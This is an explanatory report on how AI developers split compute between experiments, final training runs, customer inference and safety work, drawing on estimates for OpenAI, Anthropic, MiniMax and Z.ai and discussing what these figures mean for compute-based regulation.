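# How AI companies divide their research compute between experiments, final training runs and safety work

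## What AI companies use computing power for

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop artificial intelligence models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, often graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres that they own or rent. The industry calls this computing power "compute". A company can use its compute to serve customers or to develop new models. Development includes the long training run behind each released model and many experiments that outsiders rarely see. Safety research, which is hard to define precisely, uses the same chips.

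How companies divide their compute matters to outsiders. The EU's AI Act normally places extra duties on the developer of a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which operations count. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want to know how much compute goes to making models safe compared with making them more capable.

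R&D compute is all the compute that AI companies use to develop models, excluding what they use to serve customers. Within R&D compute, the final training run is the training that directly produces a released model, and everything else is experimentation. These categories are more useful than the popular division of compute into training and inference, which *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes. Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The popular division is too simple because companies also run inference internally as part of their research, and much of their training never leads to a released model.

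### From first tests to customers

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company built a small language model, SmolLM3, from the idea to the release. The model has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and Hugging Face trained it to predict text on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The leading companies build far larger models and publish far less about them, but they go through broadly the same stages.

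The work begins with small tests, many of them ablations, which remove or change one ingredient to see what it contributes. The ingredient may be a source of training text, a detail of the network's design or a setting of the training procedure. Engineers train one model with the change and an otherwise identical one without it, then compare their scores on benchmark questions. They test because intuition is a poor guide. For instance, scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text. Hugging Face ran most of its design tests on a model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on about 45 billion tokens. Each training run took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. When a change helped, the engineers could add it to the baseline for the next test.

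A result from a small model does not always hold for a large one. In Hugging Face's experience, engineers can safely rule out a change that harms a small model, but a change that helps needs a longer test on something closer to the final model. One way is to train the full-size model on less text. Hugging Face did this with 100 billion tokens, a little under 1% of the 11 trillion used for the final model. When even that takes too much compute, engineers use a smaller model. The developers of Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, ran some of their ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model.

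Companies also generate some of their training data. An existing model writes practice problems, worked solutions or new versions of web pages, and the developers discard the weaker samples. This is inference, although no customer is involved. Analysts disagree about how to classify this compute. Denain and Wu list synthetic data among the costs outside the final training run. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate the data towards a model's training total unless the data are public. This includes discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

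Companies also use compute for trial runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The outcome depends on settings that nobody can yet work out in advance. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open language model, explains that because theory is less developed here, the developers needed repeated trial runs to find the best settings for a given base model (a model that has been through pre-training and little else). A company can run such trials on an older base model or wait for the new one, so they often overlap with the final training run.

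The final training run has two parts, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes most of its training text and learns to predict it. SmolLM3's pre-training had three main stages, of 8 trillion, 2 trillion and 1.1 trillion tokens, with richer mathematics, code and reasoning data in the later stages. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and often reinforcement learning.

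Engineers evaluate models throughout this work because they need scores to choose between versions. Evaluation can use a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* reports that it takes a larger proportion of compute during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers before they reach a result. Companies also test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses before release.

Running a released model for customers, known as inference, takes compute for as long as people use the model. It can be unclear how much of this compute to count as the developer's, because customers can reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run the models on their own chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, follows each developer's own accounting. It includes the compute behind these cloud services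 for Anthropic, which pays for it, but leaves it out for OpenAI, which did not pay for it before 2026.

A simple breakdown by stage leaves out some large items. Some runs fail because of faulty software or broken hardware, and others produce models that companies decide not to release. Chips also sit idle, since a developer may not use its rented capacity all the time and new chips can spend weeks or months in storage or installation. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave once took about three months after delivery to start earning income from its hardware, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

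### Operations, chip time and money

Analysts measure compute in FLOPs, GPU-hours or dollars. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour.

The Olmo developers reserved 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. That is about 1.38 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.75 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes.

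Getting to FLOP requires one more quantity, utilisation, which is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The European Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation. For many language models there is also a shortcut that needs no information about chips: C ≈ 6 × P × D, with P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By the shortcut, SmolLM3's pre-training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

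Utilisation varies widely between jobs. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training. They assume less for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts, which uses a chip's arithmetic capacity less fully than training does. Experiments also tend to have low utilisation, because chips sit idle between runs and while engineers find the bugs that crashed a job. On a final training run, by contrast, a company works hard to keep every chip busy.

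An invented example shows how this affects the shares. A company spends 1 million GPU-hours on a final training run and another million on tests, using the same kind of chip, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Utilisation is 30% in the final run and 15% in the tests. The company rents the chips for the final run on a long contract at $2 per GPU-hour, and those for the tests at short notice at $3.

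| Unit | Final training run | Tests | Tests' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.08 × 10²⁴ | 0.54 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| GPU-hours | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| Dollars | $2 million | $3 million | 60% |

The gap between the first two rows comes entirely from utilisation. If all chips had the same price, the dollar share would also be 50%. So saying that tests take "a third" or "half" of a company's compute means little without the unit. Idle chips are the extreme case, because they add to the GPU-hours and the cost but contribute no FLOP.

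Another weakness of FLOP counts is that they usually treat every operation alike, even though chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore record more FLOP from the same GPU-hours.

### How small tests add up

Tests can cost more in total than the final training run, even though each one costs far less. In another invented budget, the final run uses 10 million GPU-hours, which cost $20 million at $2 an hour. Each test trains a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the tokens, so by the shortcut formula it needs 1% of the final run's FLOP. At equal utilisation, that is 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000. If the company runs 300 tests over a year, it spends $60 million on them, three times the cost of the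 final run. The final run accounts for a quarter of the $80 million total.

If the tests achieve only half the utilisation of the final run, each one needs twice the chip time for the same number of operations. The cost of testing then rises to $120 million and the final run's share of spending falls to a seventh, although its share of the FLOP is still a quarter. Large failed runs add to the totals faster than tests do, because one abandoned full-scale model costs as much as a hundred tests at 1% of that scale.

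These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up a minority of R&D compute spending at the companies they examined.

### Where the final run begins and ends

The definition of a final training run depends on the release of a model, and this makes some cases awkward.

If final training is defined by release, a very large model that a company trains and keeps for internal use counts as experimentation, even if the engineers considered the run final at the time. Meta came close to this with Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, which used 32,000 H100s and, according to Epoch AI, was never released. If the company releases the model a year later, the same GPU-hours move from experimentation to final training. An unreleased model can also contribute to a product if the company uses it to generate training data for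 a smaller model that it sells, or as the parent in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The Commission's rules leave out the compute for training the parent. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticises gaps of this kind because distillation and similar methods can use a lot of compute and make models more capable, yet often go uncounted.

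When several releases share a base model, its pre-training compute can be counted more than once. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to pre-train a model, then makes three products from it with 10 units of post-training each. Adding up the full training compute of each product gives 330 units, though the company used only 130. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting a shared base model once. The European Commission also avoids it, by treating everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposes that a company report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. In the example, that would be 110 units. The proposal is meant to spare companies from assessing every variant, but its figure leaves out the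 20 units used to post-train the other two products.

After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra days count as part of a final training run because they led to a release, but they would have counted as an experiment if the scores had not improved.

The last difficulty is how to count failed runs. During training, engineers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy all their work. If a run of 100 units breaks down at 60 and the engineers resume from a checkpoint at 50, they use 110 units, of which 100 went into the released model. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions and branches, and under that rule the lost 10 units do not count as training compute. They are still part of R&D compute and are best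 counted as experimentation. However, they are not listed separately on an invoice for the cluster, so estimates based on spending tend to include them in the final run. Hugging Face had a larger loss when it restarted SmolLM3's main run after 1 trillion tokens because of a bug in how its software split the model across chips.

### Why companies rarely publish the breakdown

Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and they seldom say why they keep this private. Competition is probably a large part of the reason. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost of a new model comes from finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can reproduce the model for a fraction of the original cost. A detailed breakdown would give that rival hints about where to look, and the size of a final training run would help it estimate how the company built the model.

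The law does little to make companies disclose how they divide their computing power. The EU rules concern the training compute of individual models. They let a developer leave out failed synthetic data experiments and exploratory research that produces only lessons for its staff, so a company can comply without adding up the compute its experiments use. Financial reports use different categories. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports much of its shared AI research under "Alphabet-level activities", which also includes philanthropy and some legal costs.

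Some companies may not have a clear breakdown to publish. The same cluster can run tests one week and a final training run the next, and a reinforcement learning trial becomes part of a product only when someone decides to release the result. Before publishing figures, a company would have to decide how to classify such work, and two companies that classified it differently would report different shares for the same work.

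## How much research compute goes to final training runs

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders estimate it from leaked investor documents, press reports and IPO filings. For a few companies, outsiders can estimate the split between R&D and serving customers. For OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they can also estimate how much of the R&D spending went to final training runs.

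### R&D compared with serving customers

In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference, which puts R&D at about 74% of the total. Although R&D's share fell in 2025, the even split suggests that spending on it rose to about $8 billion, because OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, which Epoch AI also tracks, grew from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion.

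Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Both figures rest on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. It reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%. This leaves 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI treats all of it as compute. The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches the total cloud spending The Information reported for Anthropic that year. The match is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because all the numbers came from one outlet.

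| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Leaked investor documents, plus an assumption by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports, partly of company projections |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Company filing |
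| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Company filing |

MiniMax and Z.ai unsurprisingly used most of their compute for R&D, since they had little revenue in these periods ($53 million and $27 million, respectively).

Newer figures for Anthropic are much larger but less detailed. They come from its *S-1*, the document it filed with US regulators in October 2026 ahead of its planned share sale, and from later updates. Anthropic had $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing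 by 4x per year*.

Sacra points out that the 2026 expense covers more than serving customers, so comparing it with revenue does not give the cost of inference. But if Anthropic had still spent 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, as in 2025, inference would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the entire compute and infrastructure expense. Inference costs must therefore have fallen relative to revenue, and the 60% R&D share from 2025 is not a reliable estimate for 2026.

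Even less is known about companies that develop AI inside a larger parent. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used computing capacity equivalent to 1.6 million H100 chips, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The 90% range for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, largely because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Estimates for Meta have the same problem. Without a firm total, outsiders can only guess how much compute goes to R&D and how much to inference.

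### The share of final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated the total cost of the final training runs behind each company's released models, then divided it by the company's R&D compute spending over roughly a year.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 to September 2025) | 22.6% | $32 million |
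| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. Those documents included projections for the last quarter of the year.

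The cost of the final runs is an outside estimate in all three cases. For most models, Denain and Wu started from the number of operations in the final training run and converted it to money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai assume Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, but $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3 per GPU-hour. Nobody outside the company knows the true utilisation or price, so plausible cost estimates for the same run can differ by a factor of almost five.

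Denain and Wu handled this uncertainty with a simulation. They drew a utilisation rate, a rental price and, for models whose training compute they did not know, a number of operations, each from a range of plausible values, then calculated the total cost. They repeated this 50,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the error range. Within each draw they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, because they thought that these depend mostly on market conditions. Drawing the values separately for each model would have made the total look more certain than it is, because an overestimate for one model would often have cancelled an underestimate for another.

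Denain and Wu acknowledge that all three shares have wide error bars. For MiniMax without its video models, for example, they give a median of 12.2% and a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Errors this large make the decimal places in the headline shares meaningless.

A company pays for the research behind a model months before the public sees it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases from January to December 2025. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb, and it matters more when spending grows fast. If R&D spending doubles every year, moving the spending window by one quarter changes the total by about 19%.

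### GPT-4.5 as a worked example

OpenAI's share depends mainly on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which was by far the most expensive of the models Epoch AI considered. The others included GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and the o-series of reasoning models. Epoch AI had better evidence about the size of the GPT-4.5 cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip.

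Epoch AI used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 for the number of H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It thought that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and allowed for 90 to 165 days. It used a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For each range, it gave a 10% chance that the true value was lower and a 10% chance that it was higher.

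The midpoints of these ranges are enough for a rough check. When a quantity is uncertain by a factor, the usual midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the low value times the high value. This gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Using ordinary averages, I estimate that the run cost about $480 million. It would have cost $130 million if all three quantities were at the low end of their ranges, and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. Either is unlikely, because it would require three separate errors in the same direction. Even $1.2 billion is only 24% of $5 billion.

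GPT-4o cost much less to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the geometric midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵ would cost about $44 million on H100s at 30% utilisation and $2.12 an hour. For the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base models. GPT-4.5 therefore probably accounts for around four fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs in this period, and final runs could take a much smaller share of research compute in a year without such a large model.

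### Testing the result

Research spending is the least certain part of OpenAI's total. According to Epoch AI, the leaked documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'". Amortising a cost spreads it over several years of accounts, so OpenAI may have spent more on research compute than the $1 billion charged for 2024. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Final runs are still a small share of the total under other assumptions. If the period was three years, the same reasoning gives $3 billion for research and a total of $6 billion, of which final runs are 8%. If OpenAI did not spread the cost at all, the total is $4 billion and the share is 12%.

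MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video-generation model. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the shares of OpenAI and Z.ai. MiniMax did not disclose enough to estimate Hailuo 02's training cost precisely, and Denain and Wu's 90% interval runs from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They find this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter commercially. This is a weak check, but they had little other evidence.

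However, 12% is too low an estimate for MiniMax's other models. Denain and Wu excluded the final training of the Hailuo video models but left the research behind those models in the total. If Hailuo used a third of the R&D compute, matching its share of revenue, final training would account for about 18% of the R&D compute for MiniMax's other models.

The R&D compute totals may also be too low, in which case final runs took an even smaller share. Epoch AI gives MiniMax's total as $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those quarters plus the previous one. Both cite the company's filing, so at least one figure must be wrong unless the two use different definitions. If MiniMax spent at the three-quarter rate all year, its total would be about $189 million and the final-run share about 17%. Z.ai's numbers also look odd. Denain and Wu count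 $216 million over a year, but Epoch AI's other breakdown places $183 million of that in the second half, which would mean that spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. Z.ai's total also covers only fees paid to outside compute providers and excludes the company's own chips.

A more basic limitation is that the shares measure spending, not operations, and experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final runs. Suppose that experiments at all three companies had half the utilisation of the final runs, at the same price per chip-hour. The final runs' share of operations would then be about 18% at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai. Final runs would make up half of all operations only if experiments had less than 30% of the final runs' utilisation at MiniMax, or about 11% at OpenAI. Utilisation that low seems unlikely across a whole year of research, though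 nobody has published data that would rule it out.

Prices also complicate comparisons between companies, because a dollar of compute does not buy the same number of operations at each. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet according to a leaked OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, at the end of the year. The capacity figure is OpenAI's estimate of a rival, which is one reason for caution. Anthropic may also have paid less per chip, since it relies heavily on chips made by Amazon and Google, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

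None of this changes the finding that final runs took a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies, but the differences between the companies are much less certain. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier can copy what works and so put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and they drew no conclusion because they had only three companies and such wide margins of error.

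### What the rest contains

The remaining spending, about $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, went to experimentation in the broad sense. Denain and Wu include tests at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Their figures do not break this spending down further, so they don't show how much OpenAI spent on ablations, failed runs or large unreleased models.

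The leaked documents assigned $3 billion of OpenAI's spending to "training", but final runs cost only about $480 million, so most of the $3 billion must have gone to something other than final runs. Epoch AI combined training and research because it does not know how OpenAI separated them. A company's reported "training costs" can therefore be several times what it spent on the final training runs for its products.

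Some of the remainder may also be final training, because Denain and Wu left out models that a company trained and served directly to customers without a public release. They think this hardly matters, since such models were probably light adaptations of released ones. The remainder presumably also includes any safety research that a company counts as R&D, which can't be separated in these figures from work on making models more capable.

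### Developers that publish their own accounts

Several developers have published figures for their own models, which avoids most of the guesswork about chips and prices. These figures differ widely in what they include.

The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's published cost for its V3 model, which covers only the final training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for an extension to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total came to $5.576 million. The report states that this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, but many people repeated the figure as the cost of developing the model. If V3's final run had taken the same share of R&D spending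 as those in Denain and Wu's sample, total R&D would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published its research spending and may have needed more or fewer experiments than the other companies.

Hugging Face reported that the main pre-training run for SmolLM3 used 276,480 GPU-hours, while ablations and debugging used another 161,280. The main run therefore accounted for about 63% of the combined GPU-hours.

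The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind Olmo, has compared the environmental impact of developing models with that of their final training runs. Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They found that development had about half the impact of the final training runs, which would put the final runs at about two thirds of the combined impact.

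An older account gives a lower share. In 2022, BigScience, a large international research collaboration, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, found that training the final model took about 37% of the electricity used by the project's training and evaluation jobs. Most of the rest went to smaller and intermediate models and to evaluation. Shares of electricity are a better guide to chip time than to spending, because a chip draws power at about the same rate whatever its rental price.

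Final runs took about 37% to 67% of the compute in these open accounts, against 10% to 23% at the companies Denain and Wu studied. Part of the gap must come from what each account includes. Hugging Face counted the work on one model, and Ai2 counted the work on one series. OpenAI's $5 billion covers everything the company booked as training or research in a year, including projects that led to no release and early work on later models. A company's annual total will also include exploratory research that doesn't belong to any single project. The open accounts are better measured but cover less work, so it would be a mistake to use them to estimate the share of a large company's whole R&D budget that goes to final runs.

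### Cost claims and rules based on the final run

The cost of a final training run is a fair estimate of what it would cost to train a known model again, but it understates the cost of developing the model. For OpenAI in 2024, development cost about ten times as much as final training runs.

The EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law both use a model's training compute as a rough sign of what it can do, so lawmakers don't need to know a company's whole research budget. These thresholds depend on training compute tracking capability reasonably well, and recent evidence suggests that it does so less well than many people assumed.

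In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. On a plain reading, most of these models therefore fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would still cover many models that fall between the two.

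In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, used about three times that. A 10²⁶ threshold could therefore still cover a company's most capable model while missing several that are nearly as capable.

A company can spend billions of dollars on compute in a quarter without training any single model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that many operations cost about $190 million, or about 2% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's actual costs will differ because it uses other chips and pays other prices. The expense also includes serving customers.

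The same amount of training compute also produces different amounts of capability depending on the method. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through problems at length, probably yields more capability per operation than other kinds of training. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do. Over time, better methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and developers find those methods largely through the experiments that the final-run count leaves out.

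For this reason some people would rather limit R&D compute as a whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving R&D compute while labour stays the same slows progress by about 27%. Tadepalli concludes that experiment compute explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than an earlier assessment allowed, and that this favours rules that restrict experiment compute.

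Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful about such limits. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow this kind of innovation much. This is partly compatible with Tadepalli's result, because Barnett looked at individual ideas, many of which could have been tested on a small cluster, while Tadepalli's model concerns the total amount of experimentation. A company could still run thousands of small experiments under a cap on the size of each one, so a cap on the total would be more restrictive. To enforce a cap on the total, however, a regulator would need a figure for R&D compute that companies could not lower by relabelling research as customer service, and the leaked and reported numbers so far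 are far too imprecise for that.

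## Why experiments take so much compute

AI companies run so many experiments because they can't reliably predict which changes will improve a model. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes the team's job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". Much of that work is reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute. A small experiment can show whether an idea works at all, but checking whether it still works near the scale of the final training run takes a larger experiment that uses much more compute.

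An expensive final run justifies many cheaper tests. In an invented example, a company plans a $200 million final run and has 100 ideas for improving it. Each idea has a one-in-five chance of making training 5% more efficient, and otherwise makes it slightly worse. An idea that works is worth about $10 million on this run, so a test is worth $2 million on average, twice its $1 million cost. Testing all 100 ideas costs $100 million and yields about 20 improvements. If their effects multiply, the final run achieves as much as an unimproved run costing about $530 million. In practice improvements overlap and the gain would be smaller, but the company would break even if all 20 together raised efficiency by only 50%.

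If the final run cost $20 million, the same $1 million test would bring in only $200,000 on average, so it would not be worth running. Companies with larger final runs can therefore justify more tests and more expensive ones. The results also help with later models, so a test is worth more than its effect on a single run.

In the example, 80 of the 100 tests produce nothing useful, but the company has to run them because it doesn't know in advance which they are. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One of them thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few experiments producing most of the benefit.

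### Why some tests must be large

Some changes, called scale-dependent, do little for a small model, or even harm it, but help more as training compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In this example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $190 and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about $19 million. A fair comparison also needs a run without the change, which doubles both figures.

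Engineers can often avoid the expensive test by running several cheap ones at different sizes and extending the trend in their results. If the gain in Davidson's example grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach about 1.8 at 10²² FLOP, which would be enough to show the design was promising. A run of that size costs about $19,000.

Extending a trend doesn't work if a method only starts to help above a certain model size. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on the smaller models might have dropped it.

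Nobody knows how much of AI progress comes from changes like these. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain in training efficiency. It also warns that estimates of that gain are very uncertain, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of them almost tenfold. If a few scale-dependent changes do matter that much, small tests will tend to undervalue some of the most important ideas.

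Post-training can also require large tests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI could have applied its new reasoning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but only with more experiments than it had the time or compute for. Reinforcement learning trials take more compute on a larger model because each attempt takes more to generate. OpenAI therefore used a smaller model, and the final run for GPT-5 probably took less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 still took more compute in total, because OpenAI's R&D spending had grown so much. OpenAI has not published its own account, but if Epoch AI's reconstruction is correct, a shortage of compute for experiments limited the size of a final run.

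### Whether followers can skip the experiments

If experiments mostly reveal what works, a company that learns this from a competitor shouldn't need to repeat them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways this knowledge spreads. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and outsiders can work out a method from public information. Even knowing that something is possible can help other companies decide where to put their effort. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

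Final training runs took only about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These shares rule out the strongest form of the argument, which implies that followers can spend nearly all their R&D compute on final runs. Epoch AI takes the figures as evidence that copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. A company that knows a method works still has to find out which settings suit its own data and chips, and other companies took time to work out how to train reasoning models.

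A weaker claim is that followers need fewer experiments for each dollar they spend on final training. According to Denain and Wu's estimates, for every dollar OpenAI spent on final training, it spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute, compared with $7.10 at Z.ai and $3.40 at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure fits the claim, but the gap between Z.ai and OpenAI is well within the margin of error. Three companies are also too few to settle the question, especially since they differ in size and products.

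The final run's share of R&D compute is also a poor measure of how much a company copies. A follower can train on the outputs of a competitor's model, which Epoch AI thinks may reduce the compute it needs several-fold. If much of that saving comes from the final run, the share falls even though the company is copying more. Leading companies also copy followers, by reading their papers and studying their open models. To overtake the leaders, a follower must find something they don't have, which requires its own experiments.

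### A model of labour and compute

Researchers produce ideas and write the code to test them, and the tests need compute. The formula that Tadepalli uses for this comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The exponent on labour is about 0.55, so 1% more labour raises the rate of progress by about 0.55% when compute stays the same. The exponents on labour and compute add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress.

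| Change in inputs | Calculation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labour doubles | 2^0.55 | 1.46 times |
| R&D compute doubles | 2^0.45 | 1.37 times |
| Both double | 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 | 2 times |
| Labour grows tenfold | 10^0.55 | 3.55 times |

To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much of it.

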